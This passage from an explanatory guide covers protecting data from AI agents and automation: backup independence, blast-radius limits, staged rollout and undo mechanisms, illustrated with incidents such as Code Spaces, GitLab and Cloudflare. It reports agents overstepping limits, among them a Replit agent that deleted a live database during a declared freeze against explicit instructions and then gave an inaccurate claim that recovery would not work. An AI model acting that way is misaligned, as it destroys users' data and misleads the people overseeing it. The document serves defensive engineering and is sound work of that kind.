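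Distant sites can still depend on each other. In April 2023 water leaked into a data center in one of Google's European regions. According to Google Cloud, some pages and functions of its management console became unavailable worldwide until engineers removed that region from the console early the next morning. A customer with an intact copy in another region might therefore have had trouble reaching the controls needed to restore it. When a company can't afford to copy every backup to several sites, Google recommends staggering successive backups across them, so that losing one site means losing only some of the backups.

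### Replicas and different layers

A replica protects against a failed device and, if the replica runs at another site, against the loss of a site. It isn't a backup, because it also copies mistaken deletions. Regularly exporting the database to ordinary files avoids this problem, since the files stay the same when someone later empties a table.

Google points out that the exported files may still depend on the same file system as the database, so a bug or an attack at that level could destroy both. Protecting data against a failure at one layer therefore requires different components at that layer. For example, a bug in the software that controls disks is unlikely to affect tapes. Using different components also adds a risk, because the export program can introduce errors when it converts the data.

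Copies made at lower layers also tend to be older. In Google's example, a replica receives a change within seconds, an export takes 40 minutes, and a full backup of the file system takes hours. The newest copy is the best one to restore after a disk failure, but it may already include a mistaken deletion, so a company usually needs more than one kind of copy.

On 27 February 2011, Gmail lost a significant amount of user data that its internal recovery methods couldn't restore. Google turned to its offline tape system, GTape, which it had never used on a large scale with live customer data. It restored all the affected accounts within several hours of its first estimate. Tape helped because it didn't share the failure of Gmail's own redundancy and backup systems. Tool calls also can't reach a tape on a shelf until someone loads it.

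### Code Spaces: one control panel for everything

Code Spaces hosted other companies' source code on Amazon's cloud. Computerworld reports that the company advertised real-time backups to several off-site locations and a recovery plan that it practiced. On 17 June 2014, an attacker flooded its servers with traffic and left messages in its Amazon control panel demanding a large fee to stop.

*Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduces the company's closing notice. Staff changed the passwords, but the intruder had already created spare logins and began deleting data when staff tried to regain control. Within 12 hours, the intruder had partly or completely deleted most of the company's data, backups and "offsite backups". Customers' Git repositories survived on the live servers, but all their backups were lost. Code Spaces stopped trading because it couldn't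 afford the cost of the incident and the expected refunds.

The company's claims about redundancy may well have been true for fires and broken disks, but anyone with sufficient access to the control panel could delete the copies at every location. According to Crane, PocketOS had a similar weakness, because a single API call deleted both the database and its volume-level backups.

### The 3-2-1 rule and what it leaves out

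The best-known rule for backups, 3-2-1, is to keep three copies of the data on two different media, with one copy off-site. Marks (2014), in *Code Spaces*, argued that the company had broken this rule and neglected its security. Marks would not call a copy off-site if the same console controls it, even if it is in a different Amazon region.

The 3-2-1 backup rule can sensibly be read as calling for copies that don't fail together, but it doesn't require separate credentials, accounts, providers or people. Using two media protects against the failure of a device, and keeping a copy off-site protects against the loss of a building. A company could satisfy the rule with a live database, an export on another kind of storage and a copy in a distant region, even if one administrator's token could delete all three. The rule also doesn't limit the age of the copies, specify who should hold the encryption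 key or require anyone to test a restoration.

Marks recommends keeping backups preferably with a separate service, or at least in a separate account that shares nothing with the main one except possibly billing. Even shared billing could be a weakness if an unpaid bill led the provider to suspend both accounts. Marks also suggests letting only one account delete backups and keeping its login device, a key fob, in the office safe. This works well against agents because they can't open a safe, whereas they can read a password stored in a file.

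### UniSuper: a deletion by the provider

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost a large part of its cloud system in May 2024. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google staff had set up the system in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one field blank, so the tool assigned a default term of one year. When the year ended, Google's system automatically deleted UniSuper's private cloud, a group of virtual machines reserved for the fund. UniSuper received no warning because Google sent notices only before deletions that a customer had started.

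In a joint statement with Google Cloud, UniSuper (2024) said that it kept duplicates in two geographies and that the deletion affected both. Google's later account instead describes two zones (separate groups of facilities) within a single region. In either version, duplication didn't help because both copies were part of what Google deleted.

The two accounts also differ on how UniSuper got its data back. The joint statement credits backups held with another service provider. Google's account says backups in its own storage service, in the same region, survived and were instrumental in the recovery, along with third-party backup software. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) concluded that the fund would have lost everything stored with Google without its third-party backup. That seems too strong given Google's account. The case clearly supports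 keeping a copy outside the system that holds the original, but it is weaker evidence that the copy must be with another company.

An outage on 20 May 2026 is a better argument for a second provider. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline. A Railway customer with no copies of its data elsewhere depended on a Google account that it didn't own and might not have known about. A company should therefore find out whose machines each of its suppliers uses before counting them as independent.

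### The cost of a shared cause

Suppose a company keeps three copies of its data, and each has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is:

**0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million**

Now suppose that a tenth of each copy's losses come from a cause that destroys all three together, such as a cleanup script with an administrator's token. The chance of that event is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each copy also has a 0.9% chance of being lost for its own reasons, so the total is approximately:

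**0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009) = 0.0010007, or about one in a thousand**

The shared cause makes a total loss about a thousand times more likely, although each copy is as reliable as before.

This calculation uses the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most commonly used approach to common-cause failures across industries. The beta factor, *β*, is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If each of *n* copies has a chance *p* of being lost, the chance of losing all of them is approximately:

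**βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ**

With *p* at 1%, this gives:

| Copies | No shared cause | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When *β* is 10%, adding a third copy reduces the risk by only about 7%, and a fourth makes almost no difference. With three copies, lowering *β* from 10% to 1% reduces the risk by about 90%. A company with three copies under one credential would therefore usually gain more from moving one of them to a separate credential than from adding a fourth.

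Estimating *β* is the hard part. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of 37 questions that gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the type of equipment. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, gives values from 0.1% to 30%. It gives more weight to procedures than to physical separation, and experts chose the weights by judgment. Rausand and Lundteigen also report criticism that the scores in IEC 61508 seem arbitrary.

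These values describe industrial equipment, so they are a poor guide to cloud backups. If most losses come from mistaken commands and one token can delete every copy, *β* could be much closer to 100% than to 10%.

The model also assumes that a shared cause always destroys every copy, whereas a real one may destroy only two of three. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) compares models that assign the same strength of dependence to any given pair of components. For systems of 30 components in its most stressed scenario, the average number lost in the first failure ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the model. Knowing how often two copies fail together is therefore not enough to determine how often a large group will.

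Extra copies also increase the risk of disclosure. If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Encryption reduces this risk, but the company then has to keep independent copies of the key too.

### DataTalks.Club: backups tied to the database

After an agent ran `terraform destroy` at DataTalks.Club, the owner, Alexey Grigorev, at first expected only a short outage because AWS had made a snapshot at 2 a.m. that day. The snapshot appeared in the event list, but he couldn't open it because AWS had deleted it along with the database. Until AWS staff found a hidden copy, he faced the possibility that two and a half years of students' work was gone.

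Besides taking Terraform commands away from the agent, Grigorev created backups that Terraform doesn't manage, so `terraform destroy` doesn't apply to them. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he describes a nightly job that exports the latest backup to Amazon S3 as a set of files.

The exported files no longer depend on the database or on Terraform, but they still share an account with production, so an agent with an administrator's credential could delete both the database and the exports. Grigorev turned on versioning in S3, but such an agent could delete the old versions too. He told Rootly that a larger team should use separate accounts for development and production, but that this would be too much work for one person. A second account used only for backups would remove much of the risk of losing both the database and the exports without that separation.

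### GitLab: four methods, one usable

A company can keep copies of its data in many places and still be unable to restore any of them, as the code-hosting company GitLab discovered on 31 January 2017. An engineer trying to repair a database replica meant to empty the replica's data directory, but emptied the live database's instead. The engineer stopped the command after a second or two, but it had already removed about 300 GB.

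GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what staff found when they looked for a copy to restore.

| Method | What they found |
|---|---|
| Daily export to Amazon S3 | The storage bucket was empty |
| Disk snapshots on Microsoft's Azure cloud | Nobody had enabled them for the database servers |
| Replica | An engineer had already wiped it as part of the repair |
| Snapshots for the staging system | Two were usable, one almost 24 hours old and one about 6 hours old |

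The daily export had failed because the export program was for version 9.2 of the database software and the database ran version 9.6. The system sent emails about the error, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication.

The snapshot GitLab used existed only because an engineer had made it by hand that afternoon to get fresh data for a test. Copying the data back took about 18 hours because the staging system used cheap, slow disks. GitLab lost about six hours of changes, which it estimated affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

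Each backup method failed for a different technical reason, but nobody was responsible for testing recovery with any of them. Having several methods also made it easier to leave each one unchecked. GitLab hadn't enabled the Azure snapshots because it assumed its other methods were sufficient.

### Restore tests

A restore test loads a backup into a working system and checks the result. Google lists the questions it should answer:

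- Is the backup valid and complete, or is it empty?
- Are there enough machines to restore the data and prepare it for use?
- Does the restoration finish in a reasonable time?
- Can staff follow its progress?
- Does it depend on something outside the company's control, such as a storage vault that isn't always open?

A restore test at GitLab would have found the empty bucket, and timing the test would have revealed the slow disks. Google advises running restore tests automatically and continuously, because part of the process can break soon after a successful test, and people tend to neglect tests they have to run by hand. It also recommends an alert that goes off when a recovery process stops reporting success. GitLab's system sent a message only when a backup failed, so when those messages didn't arrive, the backups appeared to be working.

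Practice also improves restoration. Google could estimate how long the 2011 Gmail recovery would take because it had simulated such recoveries many times. When it restored the deleted Google Music tracks a year later, staff used a tool they had tried in an exercise just weeks before. They still found 17 bad tapes, and a vendor initially failed to send another 1,862. The tracks survived the bad tapes because the backup format stored redundant data on other tapes.

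Tests are especially important for incremental backups, each of which saves only the changes since the one before. A company that made a full backup three years ago and an incremental one every day since would need more than 1,000 backups to restore its latest data. If each of 1,000 backups had a 0.1% chance of being unreadable, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Making full backups more often reduces the number of backups needed to restore the data.

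Grigorev's replacement system tests a restore every night. At about 3 a.m., a program creates a new database from the latest automated backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program counts the rows in one table to check that the database works. It then stops the new database, keeps it as a spare and deletes the previous night's copy.

This is a good test for a one-person operation, but it could pass by counting rows in one table even if other tables were missing. A stronger test would compare several tables with production and check the date of the newest record. The test also deletes a database every night, so its credential should not be able to delete the live one.

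A restored copy can also cause trouble if it acts like the original. When GitLab loads production data into staging, it removes webhooks (automatic messages to other services) so that a test can't send them by accident. A company that lets an AI agent run restore tests needs the same precaution, because a restored customer database may contain unsent emails or pending payments.

In October 2026 a Swedish television production lost months of editing because its backup didn't work. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The season was due to start on 22 November, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4's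 denial leaves the agent's role doubtful at best, but nobody disputes that the backup failed.

The raw footage survived, so editors can cut it again, but TV4 has postponed the season to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites *Aftonbladet*'s estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost. If the backup was broken before the deletion, one test restoration during the editing would probably have revealed the fault.

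## Blast-radius limits: how much one action can touch

Independent, tested backups let a company recover its data, but they don't reduce how much it has to restore or how many customers have to wait. That depends on the *blast radius*, the largest set of data, machines or users that one action can harm. Engineers can limit it without predicting which action will go wrong. At PocketOS, an agent responded to a credential mismatch by deleting a volume. That would have been hard to predict, but anyone who knew the token's permissions could have worked out the most the agent could delete with it.

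Blast radius differs from severity, which is how badly an action hurts the people it reaches. An agent that resets the display language for a million users has a wide blast radius but does little harm to each of them, while one that deletes a single patient's allergy record may cause a death. Neither determines whether the action is reversible. An agent that emails one customer's home address to a stranger harms only one person, but permanently. Atlassian's script deleted 883 sites, but the company restored them with at most five minutes of data missing.

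An agent confined to one database table can still permanently destroy that table, so limits don't replace backups. But a smaller loss takes less time to restore, which leaves more of the retention window for noticing the loss.

| Limit | How it works | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A credential works only for certain operations on certain data | The service that checks the credential |
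| Quantity | One call, or one hour of calls, can affect only so many items | A counter in the service or in front of it |
| Partition | Separate copies of the system serve separate groups of users | Separate machines, databases and credentials |
| Staged rollout | A change reaches a few machines first and reverts if they start to fail | The system that distributes changes |

### Permissions and the Replit deletion

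An administrator can restrict a credential to certain operations, such as reading, and to certain data. The service then refuses any other request. Railway's tokens could mostly be restricted only to certain data.

An administrator can also make a credential expire. If the token at PocketOS had expired an hour after it was created, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Expiry doesn't stop an agent from misusing a credential it is supposed to be using, because a deletion takes seconds.

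Separating production from development is a coarser restriction. The development copy gets its own database and credentials, and production refuses those credentials. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software companies, was testing an agent from Replit, which sells a platform for building software with AI. According to Fortune, the project was under a "code and action freeze" and the agent had been explicitly told not to proceed without human approval, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze evidently hadn't removed the agent's access to that database.

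The agent then told Lemkin that rolling the database back would not work. He recovered the data manually anyway, and later said he should have challenged the agent's claim. An agent's statement about whether data is recoverable is no more reliable than its other output, so the person in charge should check the storage service directly.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development should never have been able to delete production data. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking live code. With separate databases, the same command would have emptied only a development copy. Separation does not help when somebody asks an agent to work on production itself, so the other limits become important there.

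### The AWS interruption of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AI agent had interrupted a customer-facing AWS system for 13 hours two months earlier. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval.

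In its published reply, Amazon disputes the cause and blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

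The two accounts are compatible. Amazon is right that the permissions made the deletion possible, and a careless engineer could have used them the same way. But Amazon didn't address the reported decision to delete and recreate the environment in its published reply. A tool that chooses its own commands is also more likely to find an unintended permission than one that repeats a fixed script. If an agent inherits its operator's permissions, its blast radius is everything the operator could destroy, including things the operator would never think to touch.

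According to Amazon's reply, the event affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions (separate groups of data centers around the world). Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported for Reuters that the region was one of two in mainland China. The permissions were too wide, but the harm stayed within one region. Amazon calls the event brief but doesn't give a duration, so the 13-hour figure comes from the newspaper's sources.

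The Financial Times described a second incident. Amazon calls the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", but according to The Decoder, the company had also said that it did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out an internal failure. AWS has since required peer review for access to production.

A limit on blast radius has to apply to everyone who can reach the system, including people acting on an agent's advice. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and that an engineer had followed wrong advice, which an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Restricting the agent's credential would not have helped, because the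 engineer made the change.

CNBC reported that an Amazon executive planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

### Caps on quantity

Permissions usually can't distinguish deleting one expired account from deleting every account, because both use the same operation. A cap can tell them apart because the service counts how many items each call would affect, or how many a caller has affected in the past hour, and refuses to go past a set number.

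Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had no such cap when one of its own programs went wrong on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that traffic for those addresses should come to it. If it withdraws an announcement, nobody can reach the customer's services. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a new cleanup program that was supposed to fetch only the prefixes awaiting deletion. It left one value in its request blank, so the server returned all the prefixes, and the program began deleting them.

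The program withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that rate, 22 a minute, it would have withdrawn all of them in about three and a quarter hours. A cap of 50 withdrawals an hour would have limited the loss to 50 prefixes. If the counter had reset on the hour, the loss would have been 100, because the program started at 17:56 and could have used a second allowance after 18:00. A cap that counts withdrawals over the past 60 minutes avoids this.

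Stopping the program did not repair the damage. Most customers could announce their prefixes again through Cloudflare's dashboard, but about 300 prefixes had also lost their service settings, and engineers did not finish restoring them until 23:03. Laravel (2026), which hosts web applications, reported that its prefixes were locked in a "Withdrawn" state, so it had to wait for Cloudflare even though its own servers and databases were working.

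The cleanup program was part of Cloudflare's effort to replace risky manual steps with safer automated ones. *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) remarks that a system meant to improve reliability contributed to the incident. Cloudflare promised a circuit breaker that would automatically stop changes when they happen too fast or too broadly. A circuit breaker is more flexible than a fixed cap, which only has to count changes, but it has to recognize an abnormal pattern.

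A cap should count the items affected, not the commands, because an agent can delete a folder with thousands of files in one command. A limit of 100 commands an hour would hardly matter. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. A cap of 100 files an hour would have saved more than 99% of them. An ordinary computer doesn't count deletions, so somebody would have to put a program between the agent and the files to do it.

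Caps can also limit disclosure. If an agent that answers customers' questions can read only 100 records an hour, it can't leak the whole customer list in an afternoon, though small losses can still add up over weeks. The cap has to be high enough for normal work, and large legitimate jobs need another route, or staff will raise the cap for everyone.

### Cells

A ship's hull has watertight walls so that one hole floods only one compartment. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) applies the idea to software. A company runs several complete, independent copies of its system, called cells, each with its own share of the customers and their data. A thin layer called a router uses part of each request, typically the customer's identifier, to send the request to the right cell.

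In AWS's example, ten cells handle 100 requests, and if one cell fails, 90% of the requests are unaffected. A company with 30 servers can divide them among its cells without adding more, though it still has to build the router and the tools for managing the cells. Each cell has a maximum size, so engineers can test it at full load, which is usually too expensive for a large undivided system.

AWS developed cells mainly to contain faulty releases and requests that crash a server. Cells contain an agent only if its credential works in just one of them.

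### A worked example

Suppose a company has 100,000 customer accounts, and an agent with permission to delete accounts starts deleting them by mistake. If the company divides the accounts among 20 cells and the agent's credential works in only one, the most it can delete is:

**100,000 ÷ 20 = 5,000 accounts**

Suppose instead that the company has no cells but caps deletions at 100 an hour, and its staff take six hours to notice the problem and stop the agent. The most it can delete is:

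**100 × 6 = 600 accounts**

With both limits, the smaller number applies.

| Time until someone stops the agent | No limit | Cells only | Cap only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 100,000 | 5,000 | 600 | 600 |
| 24 hours | 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 72 hours | 100,000 | 5,000 | 7,200 | 5,000 |

The cap is the tighter limit for the first 50 hours. After that, the cell has no accounts left to delete. Cells are therefore most useful when people are slow to notice the damage, or when there is no cap and the damage happens too quickly for anyone to intervene.

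How the limits are enforced can change these numbers greatly. If each cell counts deletions separately and the agent's credential works in all 20 cells, the agent can delete 100 × 20 × 6 = 12,000 accounts in six hours. That is 20 times as many as the company expected, even with both kinds of limit in place.

### Staged rollout

Some actions are meant to reach every user, such as a software update or a new security setting. A narrow permission or a cell boundary would stop the action from doing its job, so engineers limit how quickly it spreads. Cloudflare already did this for software before its outages, as Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains:

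1. The team that owns a service decides which measurements show that a release has succeeded or failed, how the release will spread, and what to do if it fails.
2. The release first handles the traffic of Cloudflare's own employees.
3. It then reaches a growing percentage of customers, beginning with those on the free plan.
4. The release system checks the measurements at every step. If a step fails, it automatically restores the earlier version and can alert the team.

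Changes to configuration, the settings that control how the software behaves, skipped these steps. Cloudflare's Quicksilver system delivered them to 90% of its servers within seconds. This caused two large outages in late 2025, neither of which Cloudflare attributes to an AI agent.

According to Cloudflare (2025), its outage of 18 November began with a change to database permissions that made a query return duplicate rows. The query generated a file for the machine-learning model that identifies automated visitors, and Cloudflare sent a fresh copy to its whole network every few minutes. The file grew past the 200 entries that the receiving software could load, and the software crashed instead of continuing with the old file.

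The database change was gradual, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network repeatedly failed and recovered, and engineers initially suspected an attack. Staging the database change didn't limit the harm because the query's output still went to everyone at once. A staged rollout has to cover the last step before users, not just the step an engineer thinks of as the change.

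Most of Cloudflare's core traffic stopped. By the company's timeline, customers saw the first errors at 11:28, the main problem ended at 14:30 and everything worked again at 17:06. Cloudflare's later plan gives the duration as about two hours and ten minutes, which doesn't match that timeline.

On 5 December, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually increasing the amount of each request that its firewall inspects. An internal testing tool didn't support the new size, and they didn't need the tool, so they turned it off through the global configuration system. This change used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule, on a type of rule it had never been applied to before, and triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years.

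The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers behind 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident only three minutes after the change, but the change had reached the whole network after one minute. Better monitoring alone would have shortened the outage without reducing the number of customers affected.

### What "Fail Small" changed

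Cloudflare responded with a program called "Fail Small", which it finished in spring 2026. Most internal configuration changes now spread in stages. Cloudflare reports that a new system, Snapstone, packages each change, releases it gradually and reverts it if the measurements get worse. When a file is unreadable, the software now keeps using the last configuration that worked. If there is none, each service follows a preset rule on whether to let traffic through or block it.

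Cloudflare is also dividing services by customer group. Its system for running customers' programs now consists of several independent services, one of which handles only free customers and gets new releases first. In one week this system started more than 50 releases, often in parallel, so staged releases can still be frequent.

Cloudflare predicts that a repeat of November's bad file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. That follows from the design, but it is the company's own prediction. The February outage happened while the program was under way, in a part of the network that the new safeguards didn't yet cover.

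The benefit of staging depends heavily on the health checks. Suppose a faulty change would harm 100,000 accounts, and the company releases it to 1%, then 5%, then 25% and finally all of them. After each of the first three stages, a check catches the fault nine times in ten. The average number of accounts harmed is:

**(0.9 × 1,000) + (0.09 × 5,000) + (0.009 × 25,000) + (0.001 × 100,000) = 1,675**

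This assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching the fault, but the same measurement is likely to miss the same fault every time. If one fault in ten doesn't affect any of the measurements and the first check catches all the others, the average is (0.9 × 1,000) + (0.1 × 100,000) = 10,900. That is more than six times the earlier figure, even though the first check still catches 90% of faults.

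Deleted data is especially easy to miss, since a server that has lost last year's invoices may still respond quickly and report no errors. Reverting the change wouldn't bring the invoices back. For changes that can delete data, a company needs to track a measurement such as the number of records, and keep a copy of the data from before each stage.

### Why people grant broad permissions

A narrow permission requires listing in advance every operation a task will need, and if the list omits one, the task stops with an error. A broad permission works the first time, and its drawbacks appear only if something goes wrong. Agents make the list harder to write because they choose their own steps, so a developer may not know what a task requires until the agent has done it.

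The PocketOS and AWS incidents show that people can hold broader permissions than they realize, though two cases can't show how common this is. Asking people to be more careful seems unlikely to be enough. Before Snapstone, Cloudflare's engineers could already release configuration gradually, but it took each team considerable work, and the company found that teams didn't do it consistently. Making staged release the default changed this. Replit's automatic separation of databases similarly protects users who have never thought about permissions.

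A company can apply the same idea to agents by giving each new one a read-only credential and adding operations when a task fails without them. Setup takes longer this way, and after a few errors somebody has to resist granting the agent full access.

### Controls that reach every cell

Cells still share some parts, which in AWS's design are the router and the control plane. The control plane creates and removes cells and moves customers between them. In the example above, an agent that can delete accounts in one cell can harm 5,000 customers, but an agent with a credential for the control plane may be able to remove all 20 cells and harm all 100,000.

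AWS recommends keeping the router as simple as possible, so that it only passes on requests and there is less in it to break. The control plane can't be that simple, but it can be limited to removing one cell a day. One mistaken command would then harm only the 5,000 customers in that cell, and staff would have a day to stop the next removal.

One bad command can also reach an unrelated product through a connection that the products' owners overlook. In November the failure at Cloudflare spread to Turnstile, its tool for checking that a visitor is human. The customer dashboard's login page used Turnstile, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach the settings that might have helped them.

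### Emergency access

Narrow permissions also obstruct the people trying to repair a system. During both outages in late 2025, Cloudflare's security controls kept staff from tools they needed, and some internal tools had failed along with the network. Companies prepare for this with "break glass" procedures, which let certain people temporarily raise their own permissions in an emergency.

Before "Fail Small", only a handful of Cloudflare's staff could use these procedures, which covered few tools. The company has since built backup ways to log in to 18 important services, and more than 200 people practiced using them in a drill on 7 April 2026. Repairs should now be faster, but more people can bypass the usual limits. If one of them runs an agent under the same login during an incident, when everyone is in a hurry, the agent may gain the emergency permissions too.

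Emergency credentials should therefore expire after a short time, alert other staff whenever someone uses them, and require a physical key that an agent can't operate. The caps on deletion can still apply to these credentials, because restoring a service rarely requires purging data.

Another option is to allow the fast route only for returning to a configuration that has already worked, and to release new settings in stages even during an emergency. Engineers ended the November outage by restoring an older file across the whole network. Turning off an unneeded testing tool in December put the network into a state in which it had never run, though the change may have looked just as safe.

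## Undo inside the agent's software: checkpoints, branches and compensating steps

Returning to a configuration that has already worked is a form of undo, and developers can also build undo into the software that runs an agent. That software handles every tool call before it goes out, so it can save the old state first, let the agent work on a copy, or record which action would make up for the call. Recovering from a wrong call may then mean going back one step instead of restoring a whole backup.

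Few researchers have worked on undo for agents so far. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 127 with updating it, but only 27, about 6%, offered any rollback. Some of the 27 only correct the agent's own stored notes, and others compensate for a half-finished task. Reversing a change the agent has already made in an outside system is rarer still. The share among working systems is probably higher than 6%, because the collection includes benchmarks and background works that had no reason to offer rollback.

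*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud software, found that the evidence for agent reliability practices, including rollback, comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. It found only one study of agent applications in production.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the state just before an action. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the software works out which files, rows or settings the call would change.
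2. The software copies their contents to a place the agent can't write to, and confirms that the copy exists.
3. It carries out the call.
4. If a check fails or a person objects, it writes the copy back.

Copying only what the call would change uses few resources, and restoring the copy leaves everything else unchanged. Restoring an old file can still erase later edits to it, though.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design of this kind for an agent on a personal computer. The model runs in a process that has no access to the user's files, and a second process carries out the calls the model proposes. Before the second process overwrites or deletes a file or changes a setting, a component called Chronicle saves the full contents. The user can restore them with a command, and the agent can't alter the saved copies.

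By default, Chronicle keeps at most 100 copies, for at most 30 days. An agent that overwrote 101 files one at a time could make Chronicle discard the first copy within minutes, which is why backup guidance recommends keeping copies for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number of them. Chronicle may also have no copies of files that a script deletes, because Parallax checks the command that starts the script but not the script's contents.

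Fokou tested how well Parallax blocks harmful calls but doesn't report testing whether it can restore anything. The test sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to the second process, as if an attacker had taken over the model. In its default setting, Parallax blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate calls. One of the three that got through deleted a temporary file, and trying to restore that file would have been a good test of the undo.

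### Undoing a failed repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) test undo more thoroughly in *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. Two of the agents can only read, a third makes changes, and a fourth undoes them. Only one agent may change the system at a time, and each attempted repair can contain at most 20 commands.

STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair by calculating how badly off the system is before and after it:

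**severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines**

The weights *w* are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. If severity after the repair is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, it undoes them all. Severity may rise during a repair, because taking a machine out of service temporarily makes things worse. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, severity goes from 12 to 18 and then to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a faulty update raises it from 15 to 24 to 30, and STRATUS returns the system to 15.

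A repair that STRATUS keeps never raises severity, and undoing a repair restores the earlier severity, so no number of failed repairs can leave the system worse than the agents found it. This assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that nobody else is changing the system meanwhile.

To make exact undo possible, STRATUS saves each command on a stack, together with the earlier state of whatever the command changes. It then undoes commands from newest to oldest. STRATUS refuses commands it can't undo, though it converts some of them into safer ones. When an agent asks to delete a file, for example, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

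Chen and colleagues removed undo to measure how much it contributed. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a test suite that runs emulated cloud systems with deliberate faults.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Try another without undoing the first | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
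| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying barely helped without undo, because each failed repair left damage that made the next one harder. Thirteen problems is a small set, but the increase from three to nine is large and suggests that undo can make an agent more useful as well as safer.

On a second suite, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), while the suite's own agent solved about 9%. This result is weaker than it looks because STRATUS solved eight of the nine by restarting the failing parts, which cleared the test's artificial faults. A restart would not have fixed a wrong setting or a broken disk.

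Neither suite tested STRATUS on a live system where engineers and other programs also make changes. The severity score counts alerts, service commitments and machines, so if a repair overwrote old invoices that nobody was requesting, the score would stay the same and STRATUS would keep the change.

### Branches

With a checkpoint, users can see a bad change until somebody undoes it. A branch avoids this by keeping the agent away from the original:

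1. The software makes a copy of the files or database and gives the agent a credential that works only on the copy. The copy can share all unchanged data with the original, so it takes up little space and is ready quickly.
2. The agent does the whole task there.
3. Tests run on the result, and a person or a program looks at what changed, such as the number of deleted rows.
4. If the result passes, the software merges the changes into the original. If not, it throws the branch away.

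Programmers already work like this with Git. An agent that deletes every table in its branch has only wasted some time, provided it can't find a production credential in a file, the way the agent at PocketOS did.

Merging is the difficult part, because the live data keeps changing while the agent works in its branch. Suppose an agent is closing customer accounts that have had no orders for a year. At 11 a.m., one of those customers places an order in the live system. The agent finishes at noon, and every check passes because the branch doesn't include the new order. Merging would then close an active account, so the software has to repeat the important checks on the live data at the moment of merging.

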